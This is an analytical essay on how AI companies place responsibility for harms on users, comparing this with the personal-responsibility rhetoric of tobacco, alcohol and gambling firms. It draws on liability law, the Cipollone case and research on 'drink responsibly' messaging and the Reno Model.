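# How AI companies assign responsibility to users, and how far this resembles tobacco, alcohol and gambling

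## What it means to put responsibility on the user

With most products that can hurt people, users have some duty to be careful. A driver must watch the road, and a patient must read the label on the bottle. Tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies have often gone further and blamed the harm from their products chiefly on how customers behave, and critics now accuse AI companies of doing the same. "Drink responsibly" is a familiar line in advertisements for beer and spirits. On 8 May 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told a US Senate committee that adults should have a lot of freedom in how they use AI, and that companies need "to trust them to be responsible with the tool". A company that says such things may be describing a duty that customers really have, or giving them one that it could carry out better itself.

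Trust in adults can be a defence of free expression or a reason to leave the maker alone, and Altman's answer could be read as either. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) records that he was responding to a senator's question about the policing of online speech in Europe, and that he added that OpenAI would put "some guardrails" in place. At the same hearing, he called proposals that would make developers vet their systems before release "disastrous".

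User-responsibility framing means presenting harm from a product as mainly the result of how individuals choose to use it. A company that only tells customers to take care has not gone this far, because it has not told them that preventing the harm is up to them. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, quote Altman's remark as an example of the framing. They expect that when someone misuses an AI tool, people will blame that person's ethics and focus less on the system's capabilities and weak guardrails. This is a prediction about how others will use the idea, and it reads more into the remark than Altman said. They also accept that users bear some responsibility, so the dispute is about how much they bear and for what.

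### Cause, blame and duty

A person can be responsible for a harm by having caused it, by deserving blame for it, or by having had a duty to prevent it. People are often responsible in one of these senses but not another. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases of AI harm. In one case, a couple fell for a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. Mrs V's TikTok videos had made the cloning possible, and Mr V had failed to verify the story. Mrs V helped to cause the harm, but few people would blame her for posting videos. Who had the duty to prevent it depends on who could have stopped the fraud and who owed it to the couple to try. A firm that offers voice cloning could, for instance, require proof that the speaker consents.

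The experiment also shows that people tie blame only loosely to anyone's duty. Thirty-six per cent of the mock jurors put some of the fault on the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked for a new division among the victim, the user and the company running the system. Where jurors had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of cases, depending on the method of counting. That range is too wide to give a firm estimate, and people who read a paragraph may judge differently from jurors who sit through a trial. But even the low figure means that blame placed on an AI system does not automatically pass to the company running it.

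### Developer, deployer and user

Often more than one company is involved. The developer builds a model, the deployer puts it into a product or service, and the user uses that product. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, described such a chain at the same Senate hearing. Microsoft's Copilot assistants start from models that OpenAI develops and checks. The two companies' joint safety board then decides whether a model is safe to deploy, and a separate Microsoft board reviews the finished application. For ChatGPT, OpenAI is both developer and deployer.

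Each party's ability to address a harm depends on what it can see and change. The developer knows the training data and the test results, and can retrain the model or add safeguards (measures built into a model or product to prevent harm, such as refusals, filters or age checks). The deployer knows what the product is for and who buys it, and controls the interface and the default settings. The user sees only one conversation, but knows things about it that neither company does, such as whether a question about poisons is for a novel and whether anyone is going to act on the answer.

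In *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, Segal (2026) argues that the law too easily treats the person closest to an accident as the one who should have prevented it. The physician, driver or loan officer made the last decision, but the risk came from a system that this person could not inspect or alter. Segal would place liability on the party best able to observe and govern the risk across a whole population, judged by its control over training data, model architecture and monitoring. The argument is strong for errors that show up only in the aggregate. A doctor who sees forty patients is unlikely to notice that a tool misses one tumour in a thousand, but the company with the records of every hospital can. The argument is much weaker where the user's own purpose is the decisive fact.

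### The least-cost avoider

Segal criticizes a principle that the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi set out in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Calabresi wanted to minimize the combined cost of accidents and their prevention, so where either of two parties could prevent an accident, the duty should fall on the one who can do so at the lower cost. In *Least-Cost Avoidance*, Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007) call this party the least-cost avoider. Their examples include dangerous products, which the producer can make safer or the user can handle with caution.

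An imaginary app calculates medicine doses for a million people and sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms. Each user has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of an injury that does $50,000 of harm, so the expected harm per year is $5 per user, or $5 million in all. Each user could avoid this harm by spending $2 worth of time a year checking every dose elsewhere, or the maker could prevent it by correcting the code for $500,000.

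| Who takes care | Cost of care | Harm that remains | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $5 million | $5 million |
| Every user | $2 million | $0 | $2 million |
| The maker | $0.5 million | $0 | $0.5 million |
| Users and maker | $2.5 million | $0 | $2.5 million |

The maker should act, and checking by users on top of that would waste $2 million. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) describe the American judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a person who skips a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss. The check costs a user $2, which is less than the expected loss of $5, so a user who skipped it was careless by Hand's formula. That result is correct, but it doesn't settle whether the user or the maker should have prevented the loss, because it leaves out the maker's repair, which costs fifty cents a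 user.

Real precautions seldom work perfectly. If the new code removed only nine-tenths of the errors, the remaining harm would be fifty cents per user, and a $2 check would no longer be worth an ordinary user's time. A pharmacist who could check the same dose for ten cents should still do it. A user's responsibility therefore depends on what the maker has already done and on how good that user is at checking. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa confine their rule to accidents where care by one party makes care by the other unnecessary, and in many other accidents both parties should take care.

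The case for holding users responsible also depends on whether they meant harm. In the comments on johnswentworth's *Principles for Product Liability with Application to AI*, a LessWrong post, one reader points out that designing against user error is often cheap, because the maker pays for the change once and users no longer have to be constantly vigilant. Designing against malice is harder because malicious users will try to get around the safeguards, while they could refrain from malice with almost no effort. The reply was that a user can do far more damage with a product than he or she could ever pay for, and that the seller should then pay the rest. Even if the user could have prevented the harm most cheaply, holding the user liable does little for the victim if the user has no money.

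Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa identify a practical weakness in the principle. Courts compare the costs of care after an accident, but the parties have to decide beforehand whether to take care, often without knowing what it would cost the other side. Each then has a reason to hold back in the hope that the other will act, which makes accidents more likely. The same could happen with AI, where a developer may rely on the deployer's filters, the deployer on the model's refusals, and both on the user's good sense. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa propose regulation that fines parties for failing to take a required precaution, whether or not an accident follows. They admit to assuming an ideal regulator, one that industry has not captured.

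A deeper objection is that cost may be the wrong thing to measure. Coleman (2005), in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, complains that Calabresi replaced the question of whether A should compensate B with the question of what society should do about accidents, and so pushed wrongs and rights out of view. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, had already defended a rival principle based on the risks the parties impose on each other. On that view, a company that exposes its customers to a danger they do not pose to it in return may owe them something, whatever a precaution would have cost. Calabresi did leave room for fairness, which he described as "a veto or constraint" on the reduction of costs (quoted in Geistfeld 2014), though Coleman finds Calabresi's book unclear on the point. The objection is strongest where a company misleads people, because a firm that hides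 a defect wrongs the buyer even if the buyer could have found it at little expense.

### Three terms from the law

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective designs or missing warnings. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, its purpose is deterrence, since a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to test first and to add precautions worth their cost. Software makers have mostly escaped this liability. *How Should AI Liability Work*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, attributes this partly to courts applying such law mainly to harm in the physical world, and partly to developers supplying software "as-is" under long contracts that disclaim liability.

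Foreseeable misuse is use that goes against the instructions but that the maker should have expected and designed for. People stand on chairs, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may be defective even though chairs are for sitting. AI companies have argued in court that the user misused the product, but this defence is limited when the misuse was foreseeable. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal article on AI and fault, argues that a developer may not be liable for harm if the user deliberately got round robust and reasonable safeguards. But it would treat a developer as knowing about any risk that its own system had flagged.

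Comparative fault is the rule that divides damages among the parties, including the injured person, by their share of blame. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a victim who loses $100,000 and bears 1% of the fault recovers $99,000. Some American states add a threshold. Where it is 50%, a victim with 49% of the fault would recover $51,000, and a victim with 50% would get nothing. When a user injures somebody else and each defendant owes only its own share, the victim can't collect any share the jury assigns to a user who has no money.

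### The deflection test

Four questions help to tell a fair duty from a deflection.

1. Could the user have prevented the harm?
2. Could the firm have done so more cheaply?
3. Does the message to users replace a design change?
4. Does the firm use the message to resist liability or rules?

The first two questions come directly from Calabresi. The question about design is included because the same warning may be a useful addition to a safer product or a cheap substitute for one. The last question concerns politics and litigation. *Corporate practices and health* (Madureira Lima and Galea, 2018) argues that companies shape what the public thinks about personal responsibility and the proper role of government, as well as which products people want. A message can influence those views even when it is good advice.

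The answers cannot be added up into a score. If users could not have prevented the harm, telling them to be careful is useless. If the firm could have fixed the problem more cheaply than the user but issued a message instead, it was clearly deflecting responsibility. A company's resistance to liability proves little by itself, because the company may have a good defence.

A lawyer who files a brief citing cases that a chatbot invented could have prevented the error by looking up each case, which takes minutes in databases lawyers already use. A developer can make invented cases rarer and a deployer can link citations to a database, but neither knows which draft will go before a judge. Lawyers would still need to check citations after both improvements. A court that fines the lawyer is protecting its own proceedings, not ruling on any company's liability. Maitra and colleagues, who are critical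 of the industry, agree that such penalties are right. Responsibility could well fall elsewhere when the user is a tenant who asks the same chatbot about an eviction and lacks the training to judge the reply. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, thinks the developer or adviser may well be the cheapest cost avoider when legal or financial AI gives negligent advice.

The dosing app is the opposite case. Suppose its maker learns of the conversion error but, to save the $500,000 a repair would cost, leaves it in place and adds a line telling users to confirm every dose with a pharmacist. Suppose too that confirming costs each user the same $2 a year and that half of them do it. They spend $1 million on checking, and the other half suffer $2.5 million in injuries. The total is $3.5 million, seven times the cost of the repair. When an injured customer sues, the company points to the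 line. The customer could have checked, and a jury may count that against him. If it assigns him 20% of the fault for a $50,000 injury, he loses $10,000 of his compensation because of a defect the maker could have repaired for fifty cents a user.

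## Tobacco: free choice in advertising, lobbying and court

For several decades American cigarette companies publicly denied that anyone had proved smoking harmful, while their lawyers told juries that smokers had always known the risk and chosen to take it. The denial reassured customers and helped hold off regulation. The argument about choice gave jurors a reason to blame the smoker if they didn't believe the denial.

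### Moderation and will-power

In the 1950s many doctors thought the danger lay in smoking too much. *Tobacco and the invention of quitting* (White, Oliffe and Bottorff, 2013) traces the word "excessive" through early lung cancer research and the US Surgeon General's 1957 testimony. The idea suited the tobacco companies, though they had not invented it. If only excess was dangerous, moderate smokers had little to fear, and nobody could define moderation. Clarence Cook Little, scientific director of the companies' Tobacco Industry Research Committee, associated heavy smoking with nervous or unbalanced people. In a 1962 internal paper, the president of American Tobacco described some smokers as "excess prone" and lacking restraint. On this account, the fault lay in the smoker's character and the cure was will-power. In June 2000, Philip Morris's chief executive was still saying that "people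 who want to quit smoking can quit".

Opponents of regulation also appealed to choice. One marketing professor warned that limits on cigarette advertising would mean "the erosion of consumer freedom and the free market economy". Dwight Harken, a Harvard surgeon, told a congressional committee in 1969 that everyone should be free to decide whether to smoke, but that the decision should be well informed. The defence of free choice depends on smokers being well informed, and the companies were working to prevent that.

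Tobacco companies also came to benefit from the warning on cigarette packs. After the Surgeon General's report of 1964, the Federal Trade Commission wanted every pack and advertisement to state that smoking "may cause death from cancer and other diseases". Congress instead passed a law in 1965 that required a milder label, on packs only, and stopped regulators from requiring health warnings in advertisements until 1969. The Supreme Court (1992) described this as adopting half of the Commission's rule. The label made it harder for smokers to say they had not been warned, and the companies argued in court that the law shielded them from suits over their conduct after 1965.

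According to Corporations and Health Watch's *Origins of Personal Responsibility Rhetoric in News Coverage of the Tobacco Industry* (2014), Mejia and colleagues studied news coverage from 1966 to 1991 and found that personal responsibility dominated the industry's public arguments by the mid-1980s. They also found that the industry was using such language before the Reagan administration made it common.

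Tobacco companies seldom used the words "personal responsibility", preferring "freedom of choice". Friedman, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *Tobacco industry use of personal responsibility rhetoric in public relations and litigation*, found that the companies used this phrase in public relations to mean liberty and the right to smoke, but in litigation to mean that people who chose to smoke were solely to blame for their injuries. Friedman and colleagues conclude that the blame rhetoric used in court influenced the wider public message and helped to shift responsibility from the companies to their customers.

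That order of influence is hard to establish, because smokers had been suing since the 1950s, when public talk of will-power was also spreading. The difference in meaning is the more useful finding, since a person can have the right to smoke and still have a claim against a company that lied about cigarettes.

### Denying the danger and blaming the smoker

Assumption of risk is a legal defence against claims by people who knowingly took a chance. *Casting blame on the tobacco victim* (Daynard and Gottlieb, 1999), which supports the smokers' lawsuits, describes its traditional form. The company had to show that the injured person understood the risk, voluntarily faced it and was willing to accept it. If the company showed this, the plaintiff recovered nothing. Most American states have now made the defence part of comparative fault, under which juries weigh the smoker's choice against the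 company's conduct.

Tobacco lawyers first denied that smoking had caused the plaintiff's illness. If the medical evidence was too strong, they argued instead that the plaintiff had known the risk and smoked anyway. The two claims can both be true, since people can know of a suspected danger before anyone has proved it. But the companies had given smokers reasons to disbelieve the health reports, which conflicts with their later argument that smokers knew the risk.

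In a 1985 report for R.J. Reynolds, lawyers at Jones, Day, Reavis & Pogue argued that addiction was irrelevant if a smoker had weighed "the alleged risks" in the 1960s and found them unconvincing, because that smoker had no reason to quit. The companies could therefore blame smokers who believed the warnings for ignoring them, and argue that those who believed the companies instead had never wanted to stop.

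Companies also attributed vaguer knowledge to smokers than the law required. Courts usually asked whether the plaintiff had understood the specific danger, which takes much more than a general sense that cigarettes are bad for you. Daynard and Gottlieb cite a survey of more than 3,000 American adults, published in 1999, more than thirty years after the first warning labels. Only 40% of smokers in it thought their own risk of cancer was above average, and only 29% thought the same about their risk of a heart attack.

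Addiction was the greatest threat to the defence, which depended on smoking being a voluntary choice. Staff at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote in a 1980 document: "We can't defend continued smoking as 'free choice' if the person was 'addicted.'"

### Cipollone v. Liggett

Rose Cipollone began smoking Liggett's Chesterfields in 1942, when she was 16 or 17, partly to imitate the film stars in the advertisements. The Third Circuit appeals court recounts her history in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc* (1990). In 1952 Chesterfield advertisements urged readers to "play safe" and reported that a specialist had found no harm to the nose or throat after six months of smoking the brand. In 1955 she switched to Liggett's L&M filter cigarettes, which the company advertised as "just what the doctor ordered", and from 1968 she smoked brands made by Philip Morris and Lorillard.

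The evidence about what she knew was mixed. Her husband had told her since 1947 that smoking was bad for her, and showed her press reports about cancer. She prayed to Saint Jude to keep her from getting cancer. But she testified that she had believed that "tobacco companies wouldn't do anything that was really going to kill you". After surgeons removed her lung in 1982, she still smoked occasionally in secret. She died in 1984.

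At the trial in 1988, the jury found that Liggett should have warned its customers before 1966, and that its failure to do so was a cause of her smoking, which was a cause of her death. It also found that she had "voluntarily and unreasonably" encountered a known danger, and assigned 80% of the responsibility to her and 20% to Liggett. New Jersey law barred plaintiffs who bore more than half the fault from recovering damages, so her estate received nothing for Liggett's failure to warn.

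Her husband did win $400,000, on a different claim. The jury found that Liggett's advertisements amounted to a promise about health (an "express warranty"), which the company had broken. The trial judge had not allowed comparative fault as a defence to that claim. The $400,000 was the first award of damages to a plaintiff in an American tobacco case.

The 80% figure came from a lopsided comparison. An earlier ruling had held that the federal labelling law barred claims about Liggett's advertising and warnings after 1965. Jurors therefore had to ignore the company's conduct after that date, but they could count Mrs Cipollone's smoking into the 1980s. The Third Circuit found this unfair in 1990 and ordered a new trial on the failure to warn. It also set aside the husband's award, because Liggett should have had the chance to defend itself by proving that Mrs Cipollone did not believe the advertisements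 that presented its cigarettes as safe.

In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the 1965 law did not block damages suits, although a broader 1969 law blocked some claims about later warnings. The family dropped the case later that year. No tobacco company paid a verdict to a smoker until 2001, when Brown & Williamson paid Grady Carter, a Florida man, according to the US health department (HHS).

### Putting the smoker on trial

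In 1983 or 1984, the industry's lawyers at Shook, Hardy & Bacon ran mock trials to prepare for the Cipollone case. *Big tobacco focuses on the facts to hide the truth* (Risi and Proctor, 2019) describes these trials from internal documents. The lawyers learned that they did better when jurors thought about the plaintiff's choices and history than when jurors thought about corporate misconduct. They summed this up as "the well-prepared plaintiff tries us; we try the plaintiff". Mock jurors rated Mrs Cipollone and her family as the best witnesses for the defence, because relatives who had begged her to stop could prove that she had been warned.

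Risi and Proctor then looked for the same strategy in 159 Florida trials held between 2008 and 2016, comparing more than 21 million words of closing arguments from both sides. Defence lawyers referred more consistently to the smoker ("he" or "she"), and plaintiffs' lawyers to the companies ("they"). Plaintiffs' lawyers used "customer" almost twenty times as often as the defence. They also used "free choice" 450 times, often to attack the idea, against 32 times for the defence. Company lawyers described a life full of decisions but rarely used a phrase that invited questions about addiction. Proctor's work as an expert witness for smokers is a reason to treat the interpretation with caution. The data are public and anyone can repeat the counts, though they do not show which arguments persuaded jurors.

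By the time of these trials the companies had largely stopped denying the science. Milberger notes that the major manufacturers admitted, to varying degrees, in the late 1990s and early 2000s that smoking causes cancer. Philip Morris acknowledged in 2000 that nicotine is addictive. The companies still argued that smoking was a choice. One defence lawyer accepted that cigarettes are addictive, but told the jurors that they had to decide whether this particular smoker was addicted. The defence could argue that smokers who had quit had never been addicted, and that those who had not quit had lacked motivation.

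Juries were less receptive to the free-choice argument once they had seen the companies' own papers. In 1996 Carter told a Florida jury, "I am responsible. I bought Lucky Strikes." The jurors had also seen evidence that Brown & Williamson had concealed what it knew about addiction, and they awarded him $750,000. In Rogers v. American Tobacco, another case that year, jurors saw no such evidence and found for the company. The two trials differed in many ways, but Daynard and Gottlieb think the evidence of fraud may explain the different verdicts. In Carter's case and three later ones that the industry lost at trial, the companies dropped the defence of comparative fault. Daynard and Gottlieb suggest the companies hoped that jurors who blamed the smoker at all would then reject the whole claim.

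Many smokers' claims never reached a jury. California effectively barred individual suits by smokers from 1987 until 1998, and Texas passed a similar law in 1993, which Daynard and Gottlieb suspect industry agents may have drafted. In Florida, a group of smokers won $145 billion in 2000, but the state's Supreme Court broke up the group in 2006, so each member had to sue alone. By 2019, about 250 of roughly 800,000 possible claims had come to court.

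The lawsuits also had principled opponents, such as the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, which argued that they put at stake "our principle of individual responsibility". That principle is a good argument against a plaintiff who understood the danger and was free to stop, but a weak one if the defendant deceived the plaintiff.

### The racketeering judgment

The US government sued the main cigarette companies in 1999 under a racketeering law that Congress had written to fight organized crime. In its proposed findings, the Department of Justice (2003) described a joint "enterprise" in which the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and the Tobacco Institute had prominent roles. In August 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public.

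Kessler found that the tobacco companies had known that smoking caused disease and had denied it. They had also denied that nicotine was addictive while controlling its delivery to keep smokers addicted. They had promoted "light" and "low tar" cigarettes as less harmful although they knew this was false, and had marketed to teenagers while claiming not to. The Cipollone jury had rejected the fraud and conspiracy claims, but it considered only conduct before 1966, and plaintiffs' lawyers did not begin to obtain the main internal documents on addiction until 1994.

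Smokers received no money from the judgment. An appeals court had already ruled that the racketeering law did not let the government take the companies' past profits. Kessler banned terms such as "light" and ordered the companies to publish corrections, which began to appear in 2017 after long appeals. BCPHR's *Don't Blame the Smoker* quotes the statement in one correction that Altria, R.J. Reynolds, Lorillard and Philip Morris USA "intentionally designed cigarettes to make them more addictive".

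### "Think. Don't Smoke"

Philip Morris launched a youth campaign under this name in 1998, with television advertisements that encouraged teenagers to decide against smoking. *Trust Us*, by the anti-smoking group ASH, dismissed the industry's youth campaigns as a cynical way to make smoking look grown-up.

*Getting to the Truth* (Farrelly et al., 2002) compared Philip Morris's campaign with "truth", a rival campaign from the American Legacy Foundation that told teenagers how cigarette companies had behaved. It used two telephone surveys of 12- to 17-year-olds, one before "truth" began and one ten months into it. Teenagers who had seen "truth" tended to have stronger attitudes against tobacco. Those who had seen Philip Morris's advertisements generally did not, and they were more open to smoking. The comparison cannot prove that the advertisements caused this, since teenagers who were already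 curious about cigarettes may have been more likely to remember them. Some of the researchers also worked for the foundation behind "truth". Still, the study found no sign that Philip Morris's appeal to teenagers' good judgment achieved its stated purpose.

McDaniel and Malone (2015) found that when Philip Morris introduced a new language of "responsibility" to its staff, some employees proposed radical measures to prevent youth smoking that went beyond advertisements. The company did not adopt them.

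### Consumer choice since 2011

The two largest international tobacco companies, Philip Morris International and British American Tobacco, now talk about choice mainly when discussing e-cigarettes and heated tobacco. In *Tobacco industry messaging around harm*, Fitzpatrick, Dance and colleagues (2022) coded passages about harm, risk and the newer products in the companies' annual reports from 2011 to 2019 and press releases up to early 2021. One of the three main themes they identified was "individualization", meaning that the companies place responsibility for continued tobacco use on individual consumers. British American Tobacco, for instance, set up a website that it said would help adults "make more informed decisions about vaping". Philip Morris International said it wanted to offer better alternatives to "those who don't quit".

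Some of this may be useful to smokers, since a person who cannot stop may well benefit from a less harmful product and accurate information about it. But when the companies talk about the newer products, they leave out much of what they tell investors. *Identifying misleading corporate narratives* (Fitzpatrick, Bertscher and Gilmore, 2022) compared 170 of Philip Morris International's communications from 2012 to 2019. The company stressed transformation and better choices on its website and in its videos, while it stressed the strength of its cigarette brands to investors. British American Tobacco wrote in its 2016 annual report that "combustible products remain at the core of our business". Both studies come from a research group that works against the industry, and deciding what counts as shifting responsibility takes judgment. Still, a company that earns most of its money from cigarettes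 has more ways to reduce harm than offering smokers an alternative.

### What smokers think

Smokers disagree about who is responsible. In *Older smokers could be the strongest supporters for U.S. government regulation*, Yerger, Cataldo and Malone (2013) held ten focus groups with 76 Californian smokers and ex-smokers aged 50 or over, and showed them eleven internal industry documents. One man said he could not blame the companies, "because I still have the ultimate choice". When a woman described smoking as her own decision, another man told her she had never had the chance to make a responsible one, "because you didn't know what you were smoking".

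Participants brought up personal responsibility in nine of the groups and the government's responsibility in eight, without prompting from the documents or the moderator. Several people who accepted that companies exist to make money wanted the state to restrain them. The researchers had picked documents likely to provoke discussion, and their volunteers do not represent smokers in general. Still, the conversations show that people can blame themselves for smoking and also want the industry regulated.

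### What the companies knew

Smokers could have prevented some of the harm. A former chief executive of R.J. Reynolds asked how cigarettes could be addictive when almost 43 million Americans had given them up. Daynard and Gottlieb reply that people give up heroin too. The figure shows that quitting was possible, but not that everyone could quit without unbearable hardship. Most regular smokers had also started as teenagers, before they were old enough to sign a binding contract.

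The companies had cheaper precautions available. They could have published what they knew, which would have cost them sales but very little else, and Calabresi's sum should not count the loss of sales that depended on hiding a danger. They also controlled the nicotine in each cigarette, which no smoker could do. Instead, they offered worried customers low-tar brands. Philip Morris's researchers reported in 1980 that low-tar smokers talked of quitting more than other smokers did, "but actually they quit less".

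A company could fairly have asked a jury to hold smokers to their choice if it had told them everything it knew and had not worked to keep them dependent, but the cigarette companies' own papers show that they did not meet these conditions. Their lawyers argued that the dangers were common knowledge, though Brown & Williamson had written in a 1978 memo that "very few consumers are aware of the effects of nicotine". They also argued that people who went on smoking did so by choice, though British American Tobacco had written in 1980 that the many smokers who could not give up "can no longer be said to make an adult choice".

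## Alcohol and gambling: campaigns for responsible consumption and what they achieved

Alcohol and gambling companies admit that drinking and betting can ruin lives, whereas cigarette companies long denied the danger of smoking. They attribute the damage mainly to a minority who overdo it, and they pay for advertisements, websites and education programmes that urge moderation. Their position is easier to defend than the tobacco companies' was, because many people drink or bet for years without serious trouble, and someone who has had three pints is the person best placed to decide not to drive.

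The alcohol industry has not been candid about all the harms of drinking. *How alcohol industry organisations mislead the public about alcohol and cancer* (Petticrew, Maani Hessari and colleagues, 2018) reports that the industry and its affiliated organizations have disputed the link between drinking and cancer. That link conflicts with the idea that alcohol harms only a minority who misuse it, because alcohol raises the risk of some cancers even in people who never get drunk.

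*Should I drink responsibly, safely or properly?* (Jones, Hall and Kypri, 2017) traces the first campaigns for responsible drinking to health agencies and charities in the early 1970s. Drinks companies have since produced more and more of these campaigns, and gambling companies later adopted the same vocabulary.

### "Drink responsibly"

Neither federal regulations nor the industry's voluntary codes require American advertisers to use the phrase "drink responsibly". Smith, Cukier and Jernigan (2014), in *Defining strategies for promoting product through 'drink responsibly' messages in magazine ads*, examined 1,795 advertisements for beer, spirits and alcopops in US magazines from 2008 to 2010. Silverstein (2014), in *They Say 'Drink Responsibly,' But What Does It Mean?*, reports that 87% of the advertisements carried a responsibility message, but none of the messages gave specifics, such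 as how many drinks are too many or when not to drink at all. Corporations and Health Watch quotes the researchers' conclusion that advertisers overwhelmingly used the messages to promote the product. The researchers wanted prominent warnings instead, which outsiders would write and test on readers.

*What does the alcohol industry mean by 'Responsible drinking'?* (Maani Hessari and Petticrew, 2018) looked for a definition in web pages, press releases, reports and blogs from alcohol producers and the public relations organizations linked to them. These sources rarely mentioned government drinking guidelines when they discussed responsible drinking, and they stressed the individual's duty to manage the risk. The paper calls the term "strategically ambiguous". The documents are better evidence that the term is ambiguous than that the ambiguity is deliberate, because a company that sells in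 many countries has an innocent reason to avoid quoting any one government's limit, though it could still print the local limit on local advertisements.

In *Viewing alcohol warning advertising reduces urges to drink in young adults*, an online experiment, many participants took "drink responsibly" to mean that they should drink, within unspecified personal limits. *Visual Attention to Alcohol Cues and Responsible Drinking Statements Within Alcohol Advertisements* tracked where people looked and found that they spent a total of only 0.19 seconds on the responsibility statements in eight alcohol advertisements, or 0.65% of the time the advertisements were on screen. They looked at responsible drinking messages in a public health campaign 43% of the time. Two earlier studies had put the figure for ordinary packaging and print advertisements at about 7%, which is still small, so 0.65% may be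 unusually low.

Better messages might do more. The young adults in the online experiment felt less urge to drink after watching advertisements about alcohol's harms, although the experiment did not track their later drinking. Some industry-funded advice is also specific and sensible. Drinkaware, an industry-funded British charity, tells people not to drink on an empty stomach, because food slows the absorption of alcohol. But *Food as harm reduction during a drinking session* found that guidance from industry-funded bodies stressed individual self-control, which independent bodies almost never did.

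*The illusion of righteousness*, a study of three drinks multinationals, quotes AB InBev's claim that it spent more than $300 million on awareness and education programmes and SABMiller's claim that it invested $875 million. The study also found that the companies supported no restrictions that would reduce overall demand. *Corporate social responsibility, policy framing and strategic marketing* reports that alcohol companies in Uganda and their trade body used social media to blame harm on misuse by irresponsible individuals. One post said that "alcohol is not bad" but that its abuse is.

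British companies have used the same distinction against specific laws. *A comparative study of industry responses to government consultations about alcohol* quotes the Wine and Spirit Trade Association's objection that a higher minimum price per unit of alcohol "is not a targeted measure". The association said the policy would hurt people on low incomes however responsibly they drank, and would have little effect on the heaviest drinkers because they respond least to price. The point about low incomes is fair, but a minimum price costs each person in proportion to the cheap alcohol they buy, so it does fall most heavily on people who drink a lot of it.

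### Profits from heavy consumers

*How dependent is the alcohol industry on heavy drinking in England?* (Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2018) estimates that the industry would lose 38% of its sales revenue, or about £13 billion a year, if everyone who drinks more than the official guideline cut down to it. The British guideline is no more than 14 units a week, or about six pints of ordinary beer. The paper estimates that people who drink more than this account for 68% of revenue, including 23% from the 4% of the population who drink at the most harmful levels.

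Gambling revenue also comes disproportionately from a small group of people. The Productivity Commission's *Gambling* (2010), a report by the Australian government's economic advisory body, estimated that about 15% of people who played gaming machines every week were problem gamblers, and that this group accounted for around 40% of the money Australians spent on the machines. Estimates of that share ranged from about 20% to 60%, because heavy gamblers are hard to survey and often misjudge their losses.

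*Pills and the damage done* (McDonald, Eide and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "addiction surplus" for the excess consumption of addicted customers, who buy more, and more often, than other people. It applies the idea to alcohol, tobacco and prescription opioids. A company with such customers has a financial reason to keep its advice vague. This doesn't prove that the vagueness is deliberate, since a company can depend on heavy buyers without seeking them out.

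Some alcohol companies sought out heavy drinkers. *Recruiting the “Heavy-Using Loyalists of Tomorrow”* draws on the advertising industry's evaluations of its own campaigns. A 2004 evaluation for Miller Lite said that the brand, to be large and profitable, "had to attract these young heavy drinkers". An evaluation for Stella Artois divided its target market into "Connoisseurs", "Style-seekers" and "Headbangers", and said that Headbangers judged a lager's quality by its strength. The evaluations cover a few campaigns over more than twenty years, and advertising agencies write them to show off. They are still hard to reconcile with the companies' claim to regard heavy drinking as misuse.

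The concentration of sales complicates the second question of the deflection test, whether the firm could have prevented the harm more cheaply. Weaker beer or smaller maximum bets would reduce a company's sales. Some of those sales go to informed adults who enjoy the product, and losing them is a real loss to both them and the company. Lost sales to people who have been trying to stop are much harder to count as a loss.

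### The Reno Model

The gambling industry's idea of responsibility rests on a more elaborate theory than the alcohol industry's. *A science-based framework for responsible gambling* (Blaszczynski, Ladouceur and Shaffer, 2004) set out principles that became known as the Reno Model. Their stated aim was to bring governments, companies, health services and consumers together to reduce the number of new and existing gambling problems.

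The model's premise is that gambling is a legal recreation which harms a small number of players. The individual makes the final decision to gamble, but needs to know how the games work and the possible consequences of playing. Operators must supply that information and must not knowingly exploit vulnerable people. Governments make and enforce the rules. A 2011 version added that operators should not mislead players or develop products that encourage excessive gambling. It also stated that, once informed, "gamblers assume the burden of gambling responsibly".

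The paper gives two reasons for dividing the duties this way. A compulsory break in play interrupts everybody to protect a few, so the paper asks researchers to check whether each safeguard spoils the game for recreational gamblers. It also argues that the evidence for many measures was poor, and that policy should wait for data instead of following moral disapproval of gambling. Both concerns are reasonable. The weakness is that the machines stay as they are until somebody proves that a change would help.

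Hancock and Smith (2017), in *Critiquing the Reno Model I-IV International Influence on Regulators and Governments (2004–2015)*, argue that the Reno model gave governments an excuse for weak regulation. They say they are not against gambling, and they accept that gamblers bear responsibility for their actions. But they object that the four main Reno papers concentrate on informing and treating individuals, and offer no guidelines for electronic gaming machines, which many researchers consider the most hazardous form of gambling. They cite O'Connor and Dickerson's argument that these machines can put players into a state in which they lose control. If that is right, a player who gave informed consent at the start may no longer be giving it an hour later.

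Hancock and Smith also object to the Reno authors' links with the industry. The second Reno paper was "prepared for" the Australian Gaming Council, an industry body, which then hosted events to promote it. Shaffer's research division received about $7 million from the gambling industry between 1996 and 2009, though it passed some of this on to other researchers. Some of the authors have testified as experts in cases where gamblers accused an operator of allowing or even encouraging them to lose enormous sums. Industry funding is a reason to check an argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

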